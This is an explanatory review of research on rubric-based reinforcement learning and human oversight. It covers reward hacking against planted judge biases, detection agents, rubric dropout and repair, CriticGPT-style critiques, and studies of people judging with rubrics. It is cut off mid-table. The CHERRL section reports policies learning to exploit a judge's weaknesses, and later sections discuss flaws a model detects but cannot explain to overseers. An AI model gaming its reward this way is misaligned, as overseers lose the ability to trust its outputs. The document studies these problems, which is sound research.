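In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly what the judge's weaknesses are or when the policy found them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL in which they do know, because they put the weakness there. The training score is

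score = rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers can then watch the rubric score and the bonus separately. The bonus imitates a judging failure, since the policy gets credit for something that has nothing to do with the task.

The experiments tested four features: particular words, a fixed format, kindly phrases and self-praise. Qwen3-4B was trained with each one on general instructions and on health questions, for eight runs in total. Hacking appeared in six of them. The exceptions were kindly phrases on general instructions and the fixed format on health questions, perhaps because the policy rarely produced those features by chance and so never learned that they earned the bonus.

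For the other six, they defined the onset as the first step at which the bonus had clearly inflated the score and the feature was common among top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking, by dividing the odds that a successful answer had the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. For example, if 20 per cent of successful answers and 30 per cent of unsuccessful ones praised themselves, the ratio would be 0.25/0.43, or about 0.58.

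| Planted feature and prompts | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Kindly phrases, health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words, health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words, instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format, instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise, health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise, instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Hacking began sooner when the feature already tended to accompany good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training then reinforces the feature along with the useful behaviour, so the policy encounters the bonus early. The pattern is clear, but it rests on six runs, and the table doesn't show how common each feature was at the start, which could matter as much.

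Once hacking began, it usually spread quickly. The exception was the fixed format, which Qwen3-4B was bad at producing. Even when told to use it, the model succeeded 66 per cent of the time, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features.

Reward hacking that started late didn't necessarily do less damage. On health questions, training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1, the worst result of the three hacked health runs, even though the model took more than 450 steps to start exploiting the bonus.

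The researchers also built an agent to estimate from training logs when the hacking began. It is given the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses at a shortcut, counts how often the shortcut occurs, and narrows down when it took hold. The better version was off by 20 steps on average, compared with 33 for Claude Code, a general coding agent, using its best underlying model. A simpler monitor that read a few answers at 16 fixed points raised no alarm in three of the six runs. The comparison covers only runs in which hacking occurred, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Planted features like these are probably easier to spot than the vague, half-met criteria that GPT-4o-mini misjudged.

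### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* makes judging failures harder to exploit without changing the judge. Yang and colleagues note that many criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across prompts. If a tidy bulleted summary always satisfies the judge on that criterion, every training step rewards it. Their method randomly removes some of the criteria, usually 30 or 50 per cent, from the reward at each step. It scores all answers to a prompt against the same remaining criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

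The effect depends on how an answer gets its lead over other answers to the same prompt. Suppose one answer leads by three points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of three criteria. If each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of being removed, both answers keep an average lead of 1.5 points, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for the first and about 0.87 for the second. Training therefore gets a noisier signal from an answer whose lead comes from one criterion. The researchers present this as intuition and don't claim to have shown that it causes the improvement.

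In one experiment, Qwen3 models were trained on RubricHub prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much, both graded the models' answers to a separate set of test questions. When the 8-billion-parameter medical model was trained without dropout, its HealthBench-Hard score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72 per cent. The gap between the two judges' scores widened from 29 points to as much as 44.

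The table gives Sonnet's average score, in per cent, between steps 400 and 600, when hacking was well under way.

| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

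For the 8-billion-parameter policy, dropping half the criteria narrowed the average gap between the judges from 40.3 to 38.4 points on medical questions and from 37.2 to 29.5 on science. The change is substantial on science but small on medical questions, where GPT-4o-mini still passed a great many criteria that Sonnet rejected.

The medical gains may not be reliable either. Most settings had only one training run, but the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50 per cent dropout twice. The first run scored 26.2, which is the figure in the table, and the second scored 23.1, slightly below the policy trained without dropout. This variation also affects the result for block dropout, a refinement that removes similarly worded criteria together so that a near-duplicate can't keep rewarding the same trick. The paper reports a further gain of 2.8 points from block dropout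 in this setting, but this compares it with the weaker run of ordinary dropout. The two block dropout runs scored 25.1 and 25.9, both below the better run of ordinary dropout.

Dropout slows the decline more than it raises the peak. On science, the 8-billion-parameter policy without dropout peaked at 67.5 per cent, about ten points above the average late in training with dropout. Stopping training at the peak would have helped more than dropout, if the developer had a way to recognise it.

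Sonnet also graded against a rubric, so the experiment mainly concerns judging failures. Removing criteria at random can't add one that nobody wrote.

### Repairing the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to fill a rubric's omissions before training starts. One of their examples is a question about the capital of France. The rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

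The RubricArmor method tests a rubric by having a language model write an answer that should satisfy every criterion but has a serious defect. If a judge gives the answer full marks and a separate check confirms the defect, another model call revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The cycle runs up to seven times and stops early after three rounds without a change.

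On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.09 per cent of the time, compared with 73.97 per cent for the best competing method and 70.11 per cent for rubrics written directly from the prompt. Accuracy fell to 71.69 per cent when the model only described possible defects instead of writing bad answers. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria rather than more of them.

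The same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, acts as the attacker, confirms the defect, repairs the rubric and reviews the result, so a mistake it can't recognise will remain after every round. A rubric also can't list every false statement an answer might make, and a catch-all such as "contains no false statements" leaves the judge to find the errors without help.

The researchers then trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts with each kind of rubric. RubricArmor scored best on 13 of 15 measures, usually by a small margin. It led on every measure that corrects for length or style, and the researchers call this "indirect evidence" that it reduces reward hacking. "Indirect" seems fair, because they report only final scores and not whether the rubric score and an independent judge's score diverged during training.

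Their results complicate the finding about medical answers, because all three policies improved on AlpacaEval, which uses no rubric, even when they trained on unrepaired rubrics. Training on a rubric evidently doesn't always lower the scores that a rubric-free judge gives. The medical rubrics averaged about 26 criteria per prompt, which gave the policy far more ways to gain points by padding its answers. That may explain the difference, but the prompts, judges and length of training differed too.

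## Whether model-written critiques help people find flaws

People may notice mistakes that a model can't recognise, but they also overlook flaws, especially in long or technical work. Researchers at OpenAI have twice tested whether a model's written critiques help people notice more. Both times the model wrote its critiques without set criteria, so the results are evidence about whether critiques aid human judgement, not about the effect of criteria or about people who work from a rubric.

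### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to list as many different flaws as they could in short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The texts were roughly 2,000 to 3,800 tokens long. Labelers had no time limit and read only as much of the text as they needed. Half of the labelers also saw up to eight critiques from a model, with its estimate of how helpful each one was. They could adopt a critique with a click and then edit it.

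Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, a person wrote another honestly, and the same person wrote a third with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Each summary was used both with and without assistance, which made six conditions per question, and a different labeler took each one.

Assisted labelers found about 50 per cent more flaws in roughly the same time. Labelers working alone found a flaw in 54 per cent of the model's summaries and gave them an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With assistance, they found a flaw in 78 per cent of the summaries, and the average rating fell to 4.9. The largest increases were in minor flaws and omissions, though labelers also found more major and critical flaws.

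Labelers edited only 15.3 per cent of the critiques they adopted, so some may have accepted critiques just because they looked plausible. The misleading summaries offer a way to check this, because their writers knew what was wrong with them. Labelers found the planted flaw 45 per cent of the time with assistance and 27 per cent without it. That is a two-thirds increase, although the paper's introduction gives it as 50 per cent. This is the study's most convincing result, but even assisted labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

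The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each of the other critiques was valid. They accepted 71 per cent of the critiques from assisted labelers and 73 per cent of the rest, so assistance hardly changed the share of invalid critiques, but it did increase their number. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which, at those acceptance rates, means that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

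The size of the benefit depends on how many critiques people see. In an earlier trial, labelers found 0.74 flaws per summary without help, 1.06 with four model critiques and 1.31 with eight.

### What a model can detect but not explain

A critique can help only if the model puts the flaw into words. Saunders and colleagues devised a way to measure how often it fails to do so. The model writes two answers to the same question. To test detection, the researchers keep the answer the model rates as less likely to be flawed. To test critique, they have the model critique each answer, and then they keep the answer whose critique a person finds less valid or less severe. The gap between detection and critique is the difference in quality between the answers the two methods keep.

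As an invented example, suppose half of a model's answers are good. Choosing at random between two of them gives a good answer 50 per cent of the time. A perfect choice gives one 75 per cent of the time, because both answers are bad in a quarter of cases. If choosing by the model's own ratings gives a good answer 70 per cent of the time, and a person choosing with the help of its critiques gets one 62 per cent of the time, the gap is 8 percentage points. That gap represents cases where the model rated the better answer higher but a person reading its critiques found no reason to agree.

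On summaries the gap was positive and didn't shrink as models grew. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though people found those answers harder to fault, but they also got better at detecting flaws. The gap was also positive on a kind of logic puzzle. It was negative on addition and reading-comprehension questions, meaning that choosing by critique worked better. This can happen because the critique method includes an outside check on whether each complaint is true, and the detection method doesn't.

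A positive gap can overstate the model's unexpressed knowledge of flaws. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise a labeler's writing style and have learned that this labeler's summaries attract more criticism. It would then rate one of those summaries as probably flawed without noticing any flaw in it.

The gap matters for oversight because a person can check a critique but can only trust or ignore a number. If a model rates an answer as 90 per cent likely to be flawed but can't point to the flaw, anyone who rejects the answer has to trust the model's judgement. During training, if a model can write bad answers whose faults it can't explain, people who rely on its critiques will reward those answers.

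Model-written critiques sometimes identify flaws that a detector misses. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained detectors to tell whether someone had added a bug to a program. In the 10 per cent of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critique models still described the bug about 54 per cent of the time. A detector's accuracy is therefore not a reliable upper limit on what a model can explain.

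### CriticGPT and invented bugs

In that study, McAleese and colleagues mainly aimed to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews code. They wanted programs with known faults, so they paid contractors to add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They were also supposed to check that an existing critique model missed the bug at least once in three attempts.

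One program in the paper is supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", but it just checks whether the file's full path starts with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass. In the same review, it exaggerated how serious several other points were.

Contractors compared four critiques of each program and rated each one from 1 to 7 on several questions:

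- whether it missed any clear and severe problem
- whether it mentioned the inserted bug
- whether it contained a nitpick
- whether it contained an invented problem
- how concise it was
- how good it was overall

The reward model learned to predict only the overall ratings, although the form looks like a rubric for critiques. CriticGPT was then trained with reinforcement learning to score well on that reward model.

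For comparison, contractors from the same pool wrote their own reviews. They reported a median of five years of Python experience, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80 per cent of the time.

Inserted bugs resemble CriticGPT's training data, so mistakes that ChatGPT made by itself are a fairer test. On those mistakes, raters' preference for CriticGPT's critiques over the contractors' fell to 62.8 per cent. This figure is sometimes rounded to 63 per cent and reported as a comparison with ChatGPT's critiques, which is also correct, because raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 62.7 per cent of the time on the same kind of bug.

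A person had already caught these natural bugs, so they were easier for people to find than the inserted ones. The contractors also tended to write short reviews and sometimes didn't know the software library involved. McAleese and colleagues say some people could surely outperform the models.

CriticGPT's weakness was false complaints. It invented bugs and raised trivial points much more often than the contractors, though less often than ChatGPT. The researchers could adjust this by generating 28 critiques of a program and keeping the one with the highest value of

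reward model score + k × number of passages criticised

A larger k favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and contain more false ones.

The researchers also tested teams, in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, reword or add comments. Contractors often deleted comments but added them less often. The teams' reviews were much more complete than those of contractors working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than the contractors' own. No setting of k let CriticGPT match the teams' completeness with as few of these complaints. Contractors evidently helped mainly by removing bad comments.

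More recent models show a similar trade-off in scientific peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. On average, 92.3 per cent of the comments from each paper's top-rated human reviewer were correct. Three AI reviewers scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower but raised more significant issues. The scientists rated only the reviews, so the study doesn't test whether the reviews would help editors make better decisions.

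### Why finding more flaws differs from judging better

Suppose a reviewer has to accept or reject 100 programs, 30 of which have a serious bug. The figures below are invented.

| | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs rejected, out of 30 | 15 | 24 |
| Sound programs rejected, out of 70 | 5 | 16 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 80 | 78 |

With critiques, the reviewer catches 60 per cent more of the faulty programs but makes slightly fewer correct decisions overall, because false complaints lead to the rejection of sound code. This may still be worthwhile if a missed bug would do serious harm. The number of flaws found, however, doesn't show whether the reviewer is also rejecting more sound code. The main evaluations of CriticGPT used only programs with known bugs, so they can't show how often reviewers would reject sound ones.

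To give a preference label, a person must choose between two answers that may both be flawed. Pointing out a real flaw in each doesn't settle which answer is better.

Saunders and colleagues first had labelers compare answers, with and without critiques, and measured their accuracy against the combined judgement of five unassisted labelers. Critiques written by people improved accuracy significantly, while the small improvement from model-written critiques could have been due to chance. The researchers then turned to flaw-finding, partly because they expected an effect to be easiest to measure there. The standard they used for comparisons was also imperfect, because if a critique helped a labeler see a fault that the other five had missed, the labeler's better judgement would have counted as an error.

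McAleese and colleagues studied critiques of solutions to programming contest questions, where tests determine whether a solution works. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a working solution and a failing one. They couldn't run the code, but they could read a critique of each solution. The critiques made no significant difference to how often they chose correctly.

This is the most direct evidence on whether critiques improve judgement, and it is discouraging, but the test was hard for the critic. The problems were so difficult that ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce a working solution. The critic was an early version and had one attempt at each critique, without the search that produced CriticGPT's best results. Current models write much better code and might well do better.

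Another result in the same paper appears more favourable. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Other contractors who checked "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6 per cent of the time.

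The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 24 per cent comes only from answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Those answers were probably worse than average, so an unassisted reviewer might also have rejected more than 6 per cent of them. Persuasive but mistaken critiques could also have raised the figure, and nobody knew independently which answers were flawed. CriticGPT does seem useful for choosing which answers to review again, though that is a more modest use than improving the final judgement.

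### Simply trusting the model as a baseline

Most tests of assistance compare people who have help with people who don't. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, argue for a harder comparison, in which a method of oversight should do better than simply accepting all of the model's answers. If those answers are right 75 per cent of the time, someone who accepts all of them is also right 75 per cent of the time, without having evaluated anything.

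Two studies tested this without using critiques, so the results concern simple forms of assistance in general. In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial answer, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. When asked directly, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

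Participants' accuracy rose from 55 per cent before the conversation to 71 per cent after it, but this was still below the 75 per cent they would have reached by copying the model's direct answers, a statistically significant difference. An experiment without the model as a baseline would have missed this shortfall.

Before the conversation, half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Their final accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. Those who read the arguments were clearly more accurate on the questions that the model had got wrong, with no matching loss on the rest. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated. Participants who read the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities for their answers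 overall.

If the finding holds, it matters more than the small difference in the totals suggests. Someone who always trusts the model misses every mistake it makes, and catching those mistakes is the purpose of oversight. Overall accuracy obscures this when the model is wrong on only a quarter of the questions. Experiments should report accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers, as well as the total. Accuracy on the wrong answers alone would not be enough, because a person could score perfectly on them by always disagreeing with the model.

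The second study gave people more time and better resources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75 per cent of the time, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. One group also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. This group got 73 per cent right and the other group 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The lists may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

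After their research, participants in both groups became more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and people may have taken support for any of these as support for the conclusion. A separate group of ten people, who searched the web without seeing the model's answers, also averaged 73 per cent, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study. The group was too small to prove much, and the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random.

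A critique can influence people in a similar way. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people read the same AI-written critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement might mean that the critique anchored the readers' ratings, a concern discussed in the 2026 paper. With one conference paper and four readers, the trial is only an illustration, and it doesn't show which ratings were more accurate.

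### Why an earlier experiment was more encouraging

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a model answered difficult questions more accurately than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly sent an average of 4.5 messages, and those who answered incorrectly sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If the improvement had come from cross-examining the model, longer conversations should have led to better answers.

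They suggest that participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. This strategy can beat both the person and the model without any skill at evaluating arguments. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 per cent of the questions, and the model is right 75 per cent of the time on these and on all the others. The person's accuracy would be

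0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.80

which is 5 points better than the model. If the model were right 95 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.96, an advantage of only 1 point. Once the model knows everything the person knows, the advantage disappears.

The message counts fit this explanation but don't establish it. People probably ask more about questions that are hard for both them and the model, so longer conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if questioning the model helped. The pattern also didn't appear in the same experiment's reading-comprehension questions, where people may have contributed a different kind of skill.

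Research on other kinds of human-AI collaboration gives some support to the general worry. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. The review found no overall effect among the experiments from 2022 and 2023.

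The CriticGPT study also included the model working alone. On naturally occurring bugs, compared with critiques by unassisted contractors, raters preferred those by teams of contractors and CriticGPT 60.4 per cent of the time and those by CriticGPT alone 62.8 per cent of the time. The margins of error overlap, so there is no sign that raters liked a critique better because a person had worked on it. The teams did make fewer false complaints than CriticGPT alone, without missing more bugs, but the researchers didn't test whether the teams' critiques would help a later reader judge the code more accurately.

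## Whether explicit criteria help people judge

Unlike the OpenAI experiments, a few studies had people work with criteria themselves or with feedback based on them. Most of these studies did not measure whether people's judgements became more accurate. The clearest exception is the experiment described at the start, in which lawyers did much worse when scoring answers against rubrics than when comparing them in pairs.

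### When people follow a poor rubric

To check whether the rubric gap comes from the rubric or from the judge, Zhang and colleagues gave two people with experience evaluating language models the same task as the models in RubricBench. The two worked separately on 100 randomly chosen pairs of answers, picking the better answer using either a human-written rubric or one written by Gemini. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, with Gemini's results for comparison.

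| Who judged | Human-written rubric | Gemini-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 61 |
| Gemini | 83 | 54 |

People's accuracy fell 31 points when they switched to the model-written rubric, and Gemini's fell 29. People judged more accurately than Gemini with either rubric, but they were no better at compensating for a bad one. The drop is too large to be explained by the choice of pairs, though the two annotators may not be typical of other people.

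The meaning of the 61 per cent figure depends on how free the annotators were to ignore the rubric. Zhang and colleagues describe the annotators as restricted to the rubric, and the model judges were instructed to base their entire evaluation on it. If the annotators worked under the same rule, the figure mostly measures the quality of the rubric. For the request for explicit content about a celebrity, the model-written rubric rewarded an answer that supplied the details, so an annotator would have had to reject the refusal even while knowing it was right. Someone who could overrule the rubric might do better, although a contractor who marks hundreds of answers against a company's rubric may not have that freedom.

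The experiment also had no condition without a rubric. People working unaided might have been right 92 per cent of the time, in which case the human-written rubrics added nothing, or 61 per cent, in which case those rubrics account for the whole 31-point gap and Gemini's did no harm. A high unaided score is possible because the labels came from existing preference collections and so didn't depend on these rubrics. But the researchers selected many pairs because the worse answer looked better, which should mislead hurried readers. The result is good evidence that bad criteria can lead people to wrong choices, but it provides none that good criteria beat unaided judgement.

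### Rubric feedback for people revising essays

In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) tested a system that shows a writer's draft beside a rubric, with a row for each criterion and a column for each level of quality. GPT-4.1 marks the draft's level on each criterion. The writer can click that level to see the reason for it, or click a higher one to see why the draft fell short and get suggested edits to reach it.

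The participants were 48 university students. Each revised four short essays that learners of English had written about student jobs or a restaurant smoking ban. They revised the first and last essays without help, and the middle two with one of three kinds of feedback. A third of the participants got an overall score and a general comment. Another third got a read-only rubric with a score for each criterion but no explanations. The rest used iRULER. Those without iRULER could ask a chatbot for suggested edits.

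A language model scored the essays before and after revision, once with the rubric and once without it. The table gives the average gains on a 100-point scale. The last column uses the rubric scores to show how much more participants improved the second unaided essay than the first.

| Feedback | Gain, scored with rubric | Gain, scored without rubric | Change in unaided gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General comment | 16.2 | 16.1 | 4.2 |
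| Read-only rubric | 23.8 | 19.2 | 6.3 |
| iRULER | 30.8 | 26.7 | 9.7 |

The read-only rubric comes closest here to testing criteria by themselves. It beat the general comment by 7.6 points when the scorer used the same rubric and by 3.1 when it didn't, so much of the advantage seems to come from knowing what the scorer will look for. Bai and colleagues don't report either difference as statistically significant. iRULER's lead over the general comment was significant with both scoring methods, but its lead over the read-only rubric was significant only when the scorer didn't use the rubric.

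iRULER's gains are hard to credit to the participants' judgement, because GPT-4.1 wrote the suggested edits and the researchers' scoring method also used GPT-4.1. A participant who accepted every suggestion without reading it might have done very well. The unaided essays are more informative. Nobody can improve an essay alone without noticing some of what is wrong with it, so the larger gain after using iRULER is indirect evidence that people had become better at spotting weaknesses. But the whole session lasted an hour, and the scorer used the criteria that iRULER's users had just been studying.

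To check the scoring, Bai and colleagues had two experienced English tutors rate 96 of the essays, drawn evenly from the three groups, without knowing what feedback the participants had received. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa between the model's total scores and the tutors' was 0.88 when the model used the rubric and 0.76 when it didn't. On single criteria, it ranged from 0.53 for content to 0.73 for use of language.

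This is reassuring about the scores, but the comparison favours the rubric because the tutors used it too. A model given the tutors' own criteria should agree with them more than a model without them. Agreement was also lower, at 0.68, on a separate set of 640 essays that other experts had already marked. And the main results don't include the tutors' average rating for each kind of feedback, which would show directly whether experts thought iRULER's users wrote better essays. High overall agreement makes it likely that they did, but a model's scores could match experts' scores in general and still be too high for text the model had helped to write.

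Participants who used iRULER also became more confident about reviewing writing than those who got general comments, and they rated its feedback as more correct. Neither rating shows that they judged better. Recchia and colleagues found that people can become more confident in a model's answer even when it is wrong. Bai and colleagues also didn't plant mistakes in the feedback to test who would notice them.

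In a second experiment, 36 people wrote rubrics from scratch for social media advertisements and student speeches. They got the same three kinds of feedback, this time on their rubrics, which were judged on whether the criteria suited the task, the levels were distinct and the wording was descriptive. The finished rubrics averaged 86.3 points with iRULER, 79.7 with read-only scores and 78.4 with general comments. A language model gave these scores too, and the tutors checked only essays, not rubrics. The experiment didn't measure whether people make better judgements when they use the better-scoring rubrics, which is the outcome that matters for supervision.

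### Criteria that change as people grade

Six other people used iRULER to write a rubric, apply it to a text and then revise the rubric. One found that a criterion for organisation also measured grammar, and narrowed it. Another said that seeing the rubric in use exposed its flaws right away, but that thinking about the rubric and the essay at once was overwhelming.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call such changes criteria drift. They watched nine people who build products with language models use EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 suggests criteria and writes an automatic check for each. Meanwhile, the person marks outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks. Participants judged lists of well-known people and things that GPT-3.5-Turbo had extracted from 100 tweets. They had up to 40 minutes and talked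 through what they were doing.

Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, had a rule that every item on a list must be a proper noun, and at first they failed any list that broke it. After seeing how often the lists broke it, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

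These two kinds of change have very different implications for oversight. Someone checking answers about the medicine leaflet might start with one criterion, that the answer gives the limit as four tablets. If an answer gives the limit correctly but adds that a double dose is fine on a bad day, the checker learns to add a criterion against contradicting the limit. But if the checker notices that most answers leave out the dose in milligrams and decides that it doesn't matter, they have lowered the standard to fit what the model usually does. The proper-noun rule looks more like the second case, though the original rule may have been too strict. Shankar and colleagues had no independent record of which outputs were good, so they can't say whether the changes made anyone's judgements more accurate.

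Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely settle their criteria before judging outputs. That is a strong claim to base on nine people in one short session with no comparison group. They consider the objection that criteria might have settled with more time, and reply that participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, so new outputs would prompt new changes. They also cite research on teachers, who often update a marking scheme as they discover common errors. The weaker claim, that people who write criteria before seeing any answers will miss things, is easy to believe.

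RubricBench's annotators, by contrast, wrote their criteria before seeing any answers. People who used those lists chose correctly 92 per cent of the time, which shows that criteria fixed in advance can work well for choosing between two answers. A developer with thousands of outputs to check is more likely to find a fault that nobody expected. Developers could draft the criteria, try them on a sample, revise them, and then fix them before the final grading. They would have to grade the sample again, because its early grades were based on older criteria. Two of Shankar and colleagues' participants started by grading, and both found it useful. Another, who hadn't, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

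The study also shows how two people can read the same criterion differently. All the participants had a rule against hashtags in the lists. One took it to mean that if a tweet mentioned "#Nike", Nike shouldn't be on the list. Another wanted Nike on the list without the symbol. Both got the same automatic check, which looked for the symbol and matched only the second person's grades. More grading would not have helped the first person, because every check that GPT-4 proposed was based on the second person's reading.

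Some participants had trouble applying their own lists. Three found it hard to keep all the criteria in mind while giving a single good-or-bad mark, and wanted to grade one criterion at a time. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. When asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, the nine participants gave an average rating of 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7.

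A separate test in the same paper suggests that people are useful for choosing criteria, even if they apply them unevenly. For descriptions of products on Amazon, a fully automatic system produced nine checks that caught 49 per cent of the bad descriptions. When a person chose the criteria, four checks caught 73 per cent. Both sets wrongly rejected 39 per cent of the good descriptions. For summaries of medical conversations, both methods caught 33 per cent of the bad summaries. The researchers both chose the criteria and labelled the outputs, so the criteria probably fitted their own idea of a bad description unusually well.

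### Criteria from people who know the subject

Some criteria depend on knowledge that most evaluators don't have. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, held workshops with 10 blind and low-vision people in the UK and 17 people from the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Participants looked at images of objects from their own culture, such as a guide cane or a racing boat, or heard the images described. They said which images were fit to show the public and why, and the researchers turned their reasons into six rubrics of yes-or-no criteria. An image had to meet every criterion to pass.

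The rubrics left out points on which participants disagreed. In the guide cane workshops, for instance, they disagreed about red tape on the cane, which often signals that the user is deafblind. Leaving this point out makes the rubric easier to apply, but an evaluator who sees only the finished list can't tell that participants disagreed.

For comparison, GPT-4o wrote rubrics for the same objects. Its rubric for a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing in braille, required a screen for visual feedback. The community's rubric ruled out a screen because it is no use to a blind person. GPT-4o also asked for rows of raised dots, while the community specified how the dots must be arranged to form braille. Someone who had never seen a notetaker would have no reason to doubt GPT-4o's rubric, and would reject accurate pictures by following it. Model-written rubrics may harm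 human judgement most in this way, since people are most likely to rely on a rubric when they don't know the subject. GPT-4o did better on a traditional Kerala saree, where its rubric overlapped a good deal with the community's.

When a researcher applied the community rubrics to the workshop images, the results matched the majority of participants on over 80 per cent of them. Participants rejected most of the images, which makes this agreement less impressive. By the paper's figures, the rubric results matched the majority on about 71 of the 84 images, and rejecting every image would have matched on about 60. For the mridangam, a South Indian drum, all 16 images failed the rubric, and this still matched the majority on 88 per cent of them. Johnson and colleagues had also written the criteria from these same judgements, and they acknowledge that new images and new judgements would make a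 better test.

The person who applied each rubric had also run the workshops and led the writing of the rubric. This helped keep the grading consistent, but the main results can't show how well the written criteria work for someone who wasn't there. "No deformed canes" is clear to someone who has spent hours discussing canes, but a stranger might pass a cane with an unusable handle or fail one that folds. The workshop participants didn't judge new images with the finished rubric either, so the study doesn't show whether the criteria would have changed their own decisions.

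GPT-4o was the only judge in the main results that had to rely on the wording alone. On 300 new images, it agreed with the researchers 78 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the object. But few of these images were acceptable, so rejecting every image would have matched the researchers at least as often for five of the six objects. On single criteria, GPT-4o agreed with the researchers 98 per cent of the time about whether a cane was white, but only 39 per cent of the time about whether braille dots formed valid cells. Newer models might do better, but a criterion about what a drumhead is made of would remain difficult because neither a person nor a model can reliably tell that from a picture.

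### An experiment with four conditions

None of these studies gave people hard tasks with known answers and compared their accuracy with and without criteria. An experiment that did this and also separated the effect of criteria from the effect of critiques would need four conditions. The accuracy figures in this table are invented.

| Condition | What the evaluator receives besides the task and the answer | Correct decisions (%) |
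|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Nothing | 60 |
| Criteria alone | A list of criteria | 68 |
| Free-form critique | A model's critique, written without criteria | 66 |
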